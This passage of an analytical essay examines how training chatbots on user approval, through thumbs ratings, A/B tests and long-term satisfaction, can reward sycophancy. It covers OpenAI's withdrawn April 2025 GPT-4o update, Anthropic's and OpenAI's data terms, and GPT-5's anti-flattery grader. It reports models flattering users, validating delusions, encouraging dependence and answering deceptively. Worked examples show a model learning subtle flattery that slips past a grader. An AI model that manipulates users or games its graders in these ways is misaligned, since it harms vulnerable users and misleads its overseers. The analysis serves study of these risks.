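BGR's two statements are compatible. According to Anthropic, it did not train on an existing user's chats until that user accepted the new terms, so someone who ignored the pop-up and never came back contributed nothing. But the button users had to press was for accepting the terms, and the separate switch that allowed training was already on. Users could refuse with one extra tap and keep using Claude, so anyone who noticed the switch had a real choice. For people who clicked through the notice to get back to work,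 leaving the switch on is weak evidence that they agreed. None of these reports includes a figure for how many users left it on.

The arrangement is more accurately called "opt-out", a phrase Anthropic itself uses in its terms. The arrangement also made Anthropic less unusual, because OpenAI and Google already had the equivalent settings on by default, as BGR pointed out.

### The terms in 2026

Anthropic's current privacy policy took effect on 8 July 2026. A line-by-line comparison by ConductAtlas shows that the rule on training changed only slightly in wording. Anthropic may train on users' inputs and Claude's outputs unless users opt out, and it will still use flagged and reported material if they do. The policy now states that Anthropic "may", rather than "will", store the entire conversation with a rating. The list of purposes now includes research on the societal impacts of AI. Users'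 inputs now include whatever Claude retrieves from a connected service, so the help page's exclusion of raw content from such services matters more than before.

As of August 2026, Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* listed four ways a consumer chat could be used for training: the user allowed it, a safety review flagged the chat, the user submitted it through something like the thumbs buttons, or the user joined a program such as the Trusted Tester Program.

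A rule similar to the old consumer one still applies to business customers. According to the commercial edition of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company doesn't train on their chats by default, but it may do so when an employee clicks a rating button. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can remove the buttons for the whole organisation.

### Ratings were already allowed in

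The argument over the switch is about privacy, which matters to Joan if she doesn't want Anthropic to keep a record of her savings for five years. It has much less to do with how Claude learns to treat people like her, because that depends on the reward, which the 2024 and 2025 consumer terms don't mention.

Permission to train covers every use of Joan's conversation described earlier, from imitating the text to rewarding a predicted thumbs-up. The feedback clause is even broader because it lets Anthropic use a rating however it chooses. Its wording is the same in both versions of the terms.

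In 2024, Anthropic's rule let it train on chats that users had rated, but excluded nearly all other private chats. Anthropic could therefore have trained Claude to win thumbs-up even under this older rule, which was stricter on privacy. The 2025 change mainly added conversations without ratings.

Suppose, for illustration, that consumers hold a million conversations in a month and rate an answer in 10,000 of them, and that the training switch is on for 60% of the rest. Leaving aside flagged chats and volunteers, the old rule allows training on 10,000 conversations, all of them rated. The new rule adds 594,000 unrated ones, so fewer than 2% of the total are rated. The company gets about sixty times as much text to imitate, but no more ratings to use as rewards.

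Ranking companies by how well they protect privacy could therefore give the wrong order for how strongly their training encourages manipulation. A company that trains only on chats that users rated, and rewards its model for high ratings, creates a stronger incentive to manipulate users than one that takes every chat and has contractors score new answers to the users' requests, the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

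Anthropic's stated reasons for wanting the chats fit this use of their content fairly well. The company said it hoped to improve its models' skills in coding, analysis and reasoning, and to detect harmful content more accurately. A request to repair a program makes a good training task even without a rating, because the company can run the program to see whether the repair worked.

But unrated chats can also help train a chatbot on users' approval. A company could train a reward model on its 10,000 rated conversations, then use that model to score new answers to the other 594,000 requests. The company would have no more ratings than before, but the chatbot could learn what users approve of in many more situations. Anthropic's terms don't rule this out, though they don't suggest that the company does it.

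Users can also express approval in what they write. Joan's "Thank you, I needed to hear that" is in the log whether or not she clicks. In explaining the change, Anthropic said that real conversations offer insight into "which responses are most useful and accurate for users", according to quotations collected by meetpateltech in *Anthropic Updates Consumer Terms to Allow User Data for AI Model Training*. The example given is a developer who debugs code with a model and thereby produces "valuable signals" for later models.

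To tell from a log which answers were useful, a company needs evidence of what happened after each one. In the debugging case, some of that evidence is about the code, such as when the developer pastes in a new error message or moves on to the next task. In Joan's case, the only evidence is her gratitude. Anthropic's example is the easier case, and the quoted sentences don't make clear what the company would do with a conversation like Joan's.

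### What the privacy measures leave alone

To protect users' privacy, Anthropic separates chats and feedback from the user's ID before using them, filters or obscures sensitive details, and doesn't combine a person's feedback with that person's other conversations. These are sensible precautions against leaking secrets, but they do little to reduce any incentive to manipulate users. The cues that a user is gameable are in the conversation itself, so removing the user's ID doesn't remove those cues, and most filters for personal data would leave in Joan's hopes for the candle business.

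Keeping feedback apart from other chats makes it harder to build a reward out of Joan's behaviour over months, such as how attached to Claude she becomes, which rules out some of the more worrying possibilities. But it also means that Anthropic can't check her thumbs-up against what she writes in the spring, when the savings have run out, so a rating she would later take back counts as much as one she would stand by.

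### Who scores Claude's answers

The terms leave the matter open. Anthropic's plainest published description of its training is in its *Notice On Model Training* (2024), which it has since replaced. According to the notice, after pre-training, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and "human reviewers" judge them for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. These reviewers sound like outside raters rather than users clicking a thumbs button, because they compare several responses against set criteria. However, Anthropic wrote the notice mainly for people who don't use Claude, so the fact that it doesn't mention users' ratings doesn't prove much.

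By 2026 Claude was doing part of this work. That January Anthropic published a new version of its constitution, a long description of the values and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write in *Claude's constitution* that the document "plays a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic's accompanying announcement explains that Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including "rankings of possible responses". A model that ranks answers by a written standard is another outside rater, because it is not the person being flattered or the one whose savings are at stake.

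The standard is also meant to count against flattery. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author, argues that Claude can tell people things that are hard to hear, and that doing so without harshness is a way of caring for them. She also lists a dislike of being manipulated among the values people share across cultures. A rater that applied the standard faithfully would prefer the answer that asks Joan how many candles she sells. But a developer can combine several rewards in one training run, as OpenAI does, so one that uses a constitution for some of the scoring could still use clicks elsewhere.

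Anthropic's disclosures about particular models are more recent and less specific. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5.5 may have been trained on data that users submitted with feedback or bug reports and data they "explicitly permitted for training". The second kind has to include data from people who accepted a training setting that Anthropic had preselected, which stretches the word "explicitly". Anthropic doesn't say at which stage of training it uses either kind. Feedback could provide examples to imitate, identify failures to fix, or help train a reward model.

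Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data with software code, prose and mathematics, under a total of more than ten trillion tokens of text, but doesn't identify the source of the preference data. The term usually refers to comparisons between two answers, which are more likely to come from contractors or Claude itself than from the thumbs buttons, but developers use it loosely, so it is weak evidence of the source. Anthropic's help pages name "our users or crowd workers" as a single source of data, so they don't help to distinguish the two.

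Ratings have uses besides training. Anthropic reserves the right to analyse them to see how well its services work and how users behave, and its researchers have published a study of what real users approve of. A company can use ratings to find where its model goes wrong without rewarding the model for getting better ratings.

These documents make it likely that outside raters, both human and AI, supply much of the judgment that shapes Claude, but they don't rule out that users' approval also plays a part. Anthropic could settle whether it does by stating whether any reward used to train Claude depends on users' ratings.

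### Anthropic's case against engagement

Anthropic has come closest to discussing such an incentive publicly in *Claude is a space to think*, a February 2026 essay that promised to keep advertisements out of Claude. The essay gives the example of a user who mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertisers would explore possible causes, such as stress, surroundings or habits. One that depended on advertising would also have to consider whether the conversation was a chance to sell something. Anthropic concedes that the two aims may often agree, but not always.

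The essay extends the argument to advertisements that only appear beside the chat. Such advertisements would give the company a reason to increase how long people spend with Claude and how often they return. Anthropic doubts that these measures track helpfulness, since the most useful conversation might be a short one.

The same argument applies, with little change, to a reward based on users' approval. If a thumbs-up counts, the assistant in the sleep example again has something to consider besides what would help, namely which explanation the user would like to hear. Many people would rather blame their job than the wine they drink every evening. Anthropic doesn't extend the argument to approval in the essay, and its remark that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" comes in a passage about shopping and sponsors. As a description of training, the remark would be true only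 if the reward measured nothing but helpfulness.

In the same essay, Anthropic reports that an appreciable share of conversations with Claude are about sensitive or deeply personal matters, and it mentions early research on the risk that models reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable users. It adds that nobody should be confident about what an advertising incentive would do, because the understanding of how models turn the goals they are given into behaviour "is still developing". All of these reasons for caution also apply to rewarding models for users' approval.

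A company without advertisers still has a commercial motive to please its users. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and a subscriber who enjoys the answers is more likely to renew. A thumbs-up also doesn't measure engagement in the essay's sense, because a user can click it in a second and never come back. A company could therefore stop maximising time spent and return visits and still train its model to be liked.

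## OpenAI's April 2025 update, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward

OpenAI has confirmed that it used ChatGPT users' ratings as a reward in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. It published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a longer one on 2 May.

### From release to rollback

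OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It expected the change to be subtle and made no formal announcement, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users noticed the change in personality. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that ChatGPT was telling people they were geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential".

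In its second account, OpenAI wrote that, as well as flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Flattery was against OpenAI's own Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Fortune quoted its rule that the assistant should help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions it places ahead of every conversation. A new prompt takes effect immediately but doesn't change the trained model, so it can reduce a tendency without removing it. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

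The previous version, which OpenAI had released in late March and called GG internally, was also somewhat sycophantic. Altman complained that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

They also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update was in use for less than a week, so it can hardly account for most of these cases. How far any version of ChatGPT caused them is disputed.

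### A new reward among several

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data, and improvements to memory, the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a person's earlier conversations. The feedback change added a reward computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI didn't say who or what supplied the primary reward.

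OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them in one model. Each of the April changes had looked beneficial by itself. An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause harm when combined.

As before, training multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the total reward that flattery gains over candour across all reward signals. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its answers after the imitation stage, the primary reward gives flattery 0.3 less than candour, and $\beta = 0.1$. Training reduces flattery to about 1%. If we add a thumbs reward that favours flattery by 0.2, the total reward still favours candour, but the model flatters in about 8% of its answers. Suppose another change, without the thumbs reward, would raise flattery from 1% to about 5%. If the two effects on the odds multiply, the model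 with both changes flatters in about 29% of its answers. A team that tested each change separately would have got rates of 8% and 5%, which are easy to miss if nobody is measuring flattery.

Memory could also have worsened the sycophancy. A model trained for approval gets the most reward when it can identify which users like flattery, and a record of earlier conversations gives more evidence of this than a single message. This is only a conjecture about the April update. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

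### How much of the blame belongs to the ratings

To measure the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would usually run an ablation, which means training the model again with everything except that reward and comparing the two versions. It has published no such comparison, and it called its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". The public record therefore shows that OpenAI added the reward and that the resulting model was sycophantic, but not how much of the sycophancy came from the reward.

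OpenAI's internal diagnosis seems to have been firmer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams who examined the update found they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. This is the journalists' paraphrase, and it could equally describe filtering conversations by user approval or using approval as a reward.

GG complicates the story, because if the thumbs reward was new in April, something else must have made the March version sycophantic. OpenAI's two accounts seem to differ on whether using ratings was new. The first listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down among the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models to apply the Model Spec. The second described the thumbs reward as "additional" and said the update "introduced" it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, gathered from the second account that ratings had apparently not influenced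 the model in this way before, which surprised him because OpenAI had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI had earlier used ratings some other way, for instance to choose examples for imitation.

OpenAI had already trained on users' approval, according to a later Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted at length in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. People involved in training said that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT showed side by side millions of times a day. Staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". One of them described it as training a language model to share users' preferences, after which "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score".

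A reward learned from choices between two answers is still an approval reward, but it is less sensitive to the user's mood than one learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down. If Joan is in a good mood, she may give a thumbs-up to anything, but her mood mostly won't affect which of two answers she chooses. Her hopes for the candle business could still affect her choice, because one answer may encourage them more than the other.

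The same people recalled that prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these signals had improved little on tests of science and reasoning. Yet they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two models and pick the answer they prefer. This suggests that the training mostly taught the model to give answers people prefer. People may prefer an answer for its clear layout or friendly tone as well as for flattery. Some staff had warned that overusing the signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates.

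These recollections are anonymous, and nobody has shown that LUPO made GG sycophantic. But they weaken one possible defence of user feedback, which is that GG was sycophantic without it. The evidence against the thumbs reward in particular is still circumstantial, but the evidence against training on users' approval in general is somewhat stronger, because approval had probably been shaping GPT-4o for about a year.

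### The users in the A/B test liked it

Users' approval also helped decide which version OpenAI released. Engineers made many candidates, each with a slightly different recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some of its users in an A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

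Before the release, a team called Model Behavior, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of the team said that HH felt off because its replies did too much to prolong the conversation and to validate the user. OpenAI's managers weighed this against good results everywhere else and released HH. OpenAI has since admitted that it released HH because of the positive signals from users, and that this "was the wrong call".

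OpenAI's account of what the testers reported doesn't quite match its employees' account. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. Perhaps whoever recorded the test results never heard about that discussion. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI overruled a more specific warning than its own account suggests.

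The decision is easy to judge too harshly, because a few colleagues' unease is not obviously better evidence than the measured preferences of real users. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, notes that it can be very difficult to say what is wrong with a model, and that relying on such judgments feels risky. OpenAI also had no test that could settle the matter, although Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. The safety tests that could stop a release at OpenAI mostly concerned malicious users, and the company's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process.

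But the A/B test could not detect answers that users liked for bad reasons. OpenAI had trained HH partly to win thumbs-up, and the test also counted thumbs-up, so those answers would raise both the reward in training and the score in the test. The test could have detected a different kind of reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit mistakes in a reward model's *predictions* of what users like. Real users would not have been impressed by those answers, and their reactions would have exposed the problem, much as a second reward model did in Anthropic's early work.

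Counting return visits didn't solve this, because the count doesn't show why people came back. Someone may return to ChatGPT because it fixed a spreadsheet, or because it shows more enthusiasm for their interest in candles than anyone else does.

Several things may explain why so many people hated an update that the testers had liked. The most vocal users are not typical, and a compliment that pleases someone the first time may annoy them by the tenth. Flattery also works better in private. Joan might enjoy hearing that few people have her passion until she sees a screenshot of ChatGPT admiring the soggy cereal cafe. The A/B test measured users' reactions to their own conversations, but after the release they could compare those conversations with other people's.

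### OpenAI's changes and its critics

Most of OpenAI's promises afterwards concerned how it releases models. Problems of behaviour, such as deception, hallucination and personality, could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B test looked good. The company also promised tests for sycophancy and, in some cases, an extra trial with volunteers before release. If these rules had been in force in April, Model Behavior's complaint might have stopped HH's release.

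They don't change what the model learns from. OpenAI had addressed that in its first account, where it promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

Ryan Lowe, who had worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, was glad that the company had explained itself but thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that the signal for reinforcement learning should never come from users. He reasoned that a model that learns to cheat on mathematics problems gives some wrong answers, whereas one that learns to cheat on user metrics manipulates people.

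Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) reported that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of "optimizing for engagement". He also noticed that OpenAI did not commit, in the second account, to stop using ratings as a reward and keep them only for assessing models. He is right about the omission, but that change would have fixed only part of the problem in April, because users' approval did damage in the assessment too. Mowshowitz would also have given the internal testers something close to a veto, which addresses the problem with the assessment.

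There is a case for keeping the ratings, which OpenAI considers often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong and the user may be the only person who knows. For example, a contractor can't tell that a recipe failed in the oven. A company could use a thumbs-down to find failures and have outside raters decide what a good answer would have been. This would keep much of the information without rewarding the model for winning users' approval.

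OpenAI chose to limit the weight of user feedback instead. It told the Wall Street Journal, in the article that Low reposted, that it had adjusted its training so that these signals would not become too powerful in later models. This should help, but the right limit depends on which users one considers. In the earlier example, flattery gained 0.7 in approval with gameable users and lost 0.1 with ordinary ones. Suppose the primary reward has a weight of one and again penalizes flattery by 0.3. Flattering a gameable user then raises the total reward once the approval reward's weight exceeds about 0.43, but flattering an ordinary user never does. A sycophancy test that averages over all users would give similar results above and below that weight, because the model would treat at most 2% of them differently.

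Nobody knows how many real users are gameable. Altman has said that "a very small percentage" of users are in fragile mental states and could have serious problems. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, and that people prone to delusional thinking could make up 5% to 15% of the population. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. These figures don't measure how many users would approve of a harmful answer, but they show that even a small percentage of ChatGPT's users can be hundreds of thousands of people.

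### Whether long-term satisfaction is a safer reward

OpenAI first blamed the problem on focusing too much on "short-term feedback" and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Giving weight to long-term satisfaction would correct that, and it looks like a real improvement in Joan's case. If she quits her job because the chatbot encouraged her to and runs out of money by spring, she will no longer be grateful. A reward that includes her opinion six months later would penalise the flattery she initially gave a thumbs-up.

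The improvement is limited to harm that she recognises as harm. Over six months a chatbot can become the confidant she consults about everything, and she may then report that she is delighted with it. In the notation used earlier, her later approval depends on a later state of mind, $u'_H$, which every answer in between has helped to shape. The model's answers therefore still influence the state of mind in which she judges them, but over a longer period. The longer period can even add incentives to influence it, as with Carroll and colleagues' recommender, for which converting Bob increases the total reward only over at least three steps.

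Suppose the company adds Joan's approval now, weighted by $1-w$, to her satisfaction in six months, weighted by $w$. The numbers are again invented.

| How the chatbot treats Joan | Approval now | Satisfaction in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Candour | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Encouraging her to depend on it | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Flattery gets the highest reward when $w$ is below about 0.29, and encouraging dependence does above that, so candour never comes first. If she comes to regret depending on the chatbot, so that her satisfaction after six months is 0.5 instead of 0.8, candour gets the highest reward whenever $w$ is above one half. A long-term reward therefore works only if people who have come to depend on a chatbot end up regretting it.

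There is some evidence that many don't. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5, users protested until Altman restored the old model for paying subscribers. One of them wrote to him that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o should count as "a measure of success". Those bonds are at least good evidence that people were satisfied with the model.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The study doesn't prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more. But it is a reason not to treat frequent use as a sign that people are doing well.

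Long-term satisfaction is also hard to use in practice. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, so a rating given after six months would arrive two updates late. By then Joan has read hundreds of answers, and it isn't clear which of them affected her satisfaction. Training on something that predicts long-term satisfaction and can be measured within days, such as return visits, would make the reward short-term again and closer to engagement than a thumbs-up was.

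### What OpenAI has said since

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain how. It said it was also working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, beyond whether someone liked an answer in the moment. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for.

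Some of the plans in the post would help Joan directly. Asked "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT would no longer give an answer but would help the person weigh the decision, and whether to leave a safe job is a similar question. OpenAI had also worked with more than 90 physicians to write standards for evaluating complex conversations. Outside raters assign the scores based on such standards, so a user's gratitude doesn't raise them.

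But OpenAI also tracks how often people come back, which it takes as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. It expects people whom ChatGPT helps to subscribe long-term, and describes its goals as aligned with theirs. This reasoning holds for someone who returns because ChatGPT helped with a spreadsheet, but when someone returns because the chatbot has become their closest friend, it assumes that ChatGPT is helping them, which is the main thing in question.

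Commercial pressure soon made return visits more important. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a target affects which rewards employees try and which version wins the next A/B test, even though it isn't itself a reward for the model.

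*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that in a December memo Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The reporters interpreted this as a call to rely more on data that includes one-click feedback, and wrote that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such data. One person who had worked on GPT-4o recalled the effect of such training on daily use as "a 'wow' bump". The quoted parts of the memo don't specify whether the signals would be used as a reward, a filter or a test, though Altman's example of success was reaching the top of LM Arena, where people vote for the answer they like.

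An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company balances user feedback with expert review, several safety systems and extensive testing, so that ChatGPT can become warmer "without it becoming overly agreeable". She came close to confirming that user feedback still influences training.

Later models partly restored what users had missed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI considered users' fondness for GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm themselves. OpenAI may have learned of this fondness from complaints that staff read, which is a much safer way to use feedback than as a reward. Letting users set the tone is also safer, since they at least know they have asked for a friendly chatbot.

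*Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI was putting more weight on having ChatGPT contradict users when there is reason to. OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec, including its treatment of sycophancy, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Clearer rules can make outside raters stricter about flattery, but they don't settle how much users' ratings should count. The Model Spec already ruled out sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

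## ChatGPT conversations as training tasks, and GPT-5's training against flattery

In August 2025, a little over three months after withdrawing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI released that model's successor, GPT-5, which it had trained against flattery. The company had the model respond to conversations like those people have with ChatGPT and rewarded the less sycophantic answers, without asking users which answers they liked. This is content use, and how much OpenAI can use real conversations this way depends on its data terms.

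### What OpenAI may train on

As of November 2026, OpenAI trains by default on chats from personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can turn this off with the "Improve the model for everyone" switch. By default, OpenAI does not train on data from business, education and healthcare workspaces or from its API.

| Conversation | May OpenAI train on it with the switch on? | With the switch off? |
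|---|---|---|
| Ordinary personal chat | Yes | No |
| Personal chat in which the user rated an answer | Yes | Yes, the entire conversation |
| Temporary chat, unless the user saves it | No | No |
| Session in a Trusted Access programme, for sensitive work such as cybersecurity | Yes | Yes, to strengthen safeguards |
| Business or API use | No, unless the organisation opts in | No, unless the organisation opts in |

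OpenAI's rule on ratings is nearly the same as Anthropic's. If Joan has turned the switch off and clicks the thumbs-down because an answer about her savings was careless, she gives OpenAI permission to train on that conversation. She might not know this even if she had read up on it, because the help-centre edition of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains the rule, but an edition on OpenAI's main website, dated March 2026, doesn't mention it.

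Turning the switch off affects only new conversations. Voice mode and the project environments that people open in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, have their own settings. One way API customers can opt in is by giving feedback in the Playground, the page where most of the customer requests for InstructGPT came from.

In September 2026, users complained on the forum Hacker News that the switch had turned itself back on. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on an anonymous blog, collects their reports. One person found the switch on again a week after turning it off, and another noticed the change after resubscribing and updating the app. Several users, notably in the European Union, said theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied in the thread that the company takes great care over privacy, but didn't explain the reports.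 Separately, a developer suggested that one opt-out might not be enough, since users can opt out either in the app or through a privacy portal. OpenAI called this "flatly false" and said that either is sufficient. The reports about the switch conflict and nobody seems to have tested them, so they are only weak evidence of a fault and don't indicate that OpenAI turned the switch back on deliberately.

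### A reward for not flattering

OpenAI explains the training in two sentences of the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the document it published about the model's safety. It used "conversations representative of production data", evaluated the model's responses to them, and gave each a score for sycophancy, which served as a reward signal. ("Production" means the version of ChatGPT that the public uses.)

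If Joan's question were one of the tasks, a grader would give a high sycophancy score to a new answer that praised her rare passion and a low score to one that asked about her candle sales. Training would then make answers like the second more likely.

OpenAI hasn't published how it combined this score with its other rewards. The simplest way would be to subtract it:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, g(x,y)$$

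Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward from everything else, $g(x,y)$ is the sycophancy score, and $\lambda$ is its weight. The score depends on the request and the answer but not on $u'$, the user's state of mind after reading, because no user reads the answer during training. The model gets no reward from $g$ for convincing Joan that her business will succeed, and an answer that would have delighted her may lower its reward.

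The penalty can also protect the gameable users whom an average would hide. In the earlier example, flattering a gameable user gained 0.7 in approval and lost 0.3 in the primary reward, so it raised the total reward once approval had a weight above about 0.43. If the sycophancy penalty subtracts another 0.3, flattery raises the total only when approval has a weight above about 0.86. The penalty is the same for gameable users as for everyone else, provided the grader recognises flattery in their conversations too.

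But training can penalize flattery and still reward approval. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether it also trained GPT-5 with the reward from April based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or with the comparisons between answers it had used to train GPT-4o.

The phrase "representative of production data" could mean that OpenAI took the conversations from its logs of users' conversations, or that it had people or models write similar ones. The source matters a great deal for privacy, but it doesn't change the incentive, because the grader would score the answers the same way.

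### The results

OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of realistic user messages that could provoke a bad response. GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. GPT-5's fast model, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, which is 64% lower than GPT-4o. The model gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.040, which is 72% lower. One sentence in the card lists the GPT-4o and gpt-5-main scores in the wrong order, but the table has them right. OpenAI doesn't define the scale, so the scores can't be read as percentages of answers.

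It then measured the fast model on real traffic from early A/B tests. In a random sample of answers, sycophantic ones were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the most recent GPT-4o. The card doesn't give the underlying rates. For example, if one in 50 GPT-4o answers had been sycophantic, a 69% reduction would leave about one in 160.

OpenAI made better use of this A/B test than of the one in April, when it released a sycophantic model partly because users liked the new version. This test measured a property of the answers, so users who enjoyed being flattered couldn't improve the result.

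Both tests share a weakness, however. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to lower a sycophancy score and then reported lower sycophancy scores. If the same grader, or a similar one, was used for both training and testing, the results would look good even if the model had partly learned to satisfy that grader. Testing on real traffic shows that the improvement extends beyond the training conversations, but it doesn't show whether the grader is accurate. OpenAI later gave a related warning in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) about its tests for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or an email). Those tests came from the same data as the training examples, so they didn't show how the model would cope with new attacks.

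The best outside evidence that GPT-5 was less agreeable is that many users complained about it, though they could have been reacting to a colder tone rather than to more candour. The drop of nearly two-thirds is probably too large for a flawed grader to explain all of it, but a check by an independent grader would have been more informative than a second test by OpenAI.

### When the grader is wrong

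OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5 card that models may learn to "'trick' fallible graders", because a successful trick earns a high reward. With sycophancy, the most likely trick is flattery that the grader doesn't recognise. A grader can easily spot a line like "Few people have your passion", but would find it harder to object to an answer that politely accepts Joan's premise and gives her a six-step plan for resigning.

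Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the imitation stage 10% of a model's answers flatter openly and another 10% flatter subtly. Some other reward favours both kinds by 0.2, either because users approve of them or because outside raters like agreeable answers. The grader flags an openly flattering answer with probability 0.9 and a subtly flattering one with probability 0.1, and each flag costs 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, as before, training has this effect:

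| Kind of answer | Share before | Average gain over candour | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 80% | 0 | 64% |
| Subtly flattering | 10% | 0.15 | 36% |
| Openly flattering | 10% | −0.25 | Under 1% |

The share of flattering answers has risen from 20% to 36% over training, but the share of answers the grader flags has fallen from 10% to about 4%. The company's chart therefore shows sycophancy falling by more than half, and a company that relied on the grader's figures would think the problem nearly solved. The grader has still helped, because without it the other reward would have pushed the share of flattering answers to 65%.

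A grader can also make the opposite mistake and penalize encouragement that is deserved. If Joan's accounts showed that she already sells 1,200 candles a month and needs to sell only 900 to cover her rent, the right answer would be encouraging. A grader that flags all encouragement would teach the model to withhold it, and over a long training run the model could become grudging with everyone.

How often graders make mistakes depends on the task. For another part of the GPT-5 card, OpenAI used a language model with web access to find factual errors in answers, and compared its results with those of people who checked the same claims independently. The model and the people agreed 75% of the time. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the model tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The card has no such comparison for sycophancy, which is harder to judge because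 looking up a fact can't settle whether an answer was too kind.

A company can correct a grader's mistakes once it finds them. When testers removed the images that questions referred to, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, often answered as though it could see them. OpenAI rated 87% of o3's answers in that test as deceptive. For GPT-5, OpenAI built training tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do them. This reduced the rate to 9% for gpt-5-thinking. It is much harder to change what real users reward, because a company can't stop people such as Joan from liking encouragement.

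### Real conversations as a test

By March 2026, OpenAI was clearer about where its conversations came from. Its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking describes a trial of a new pre-release check. OpenAI took recent ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite the last answer in each. Software then labelled the new answers for violations of OpenAI's rules and for deceptive behaviour.

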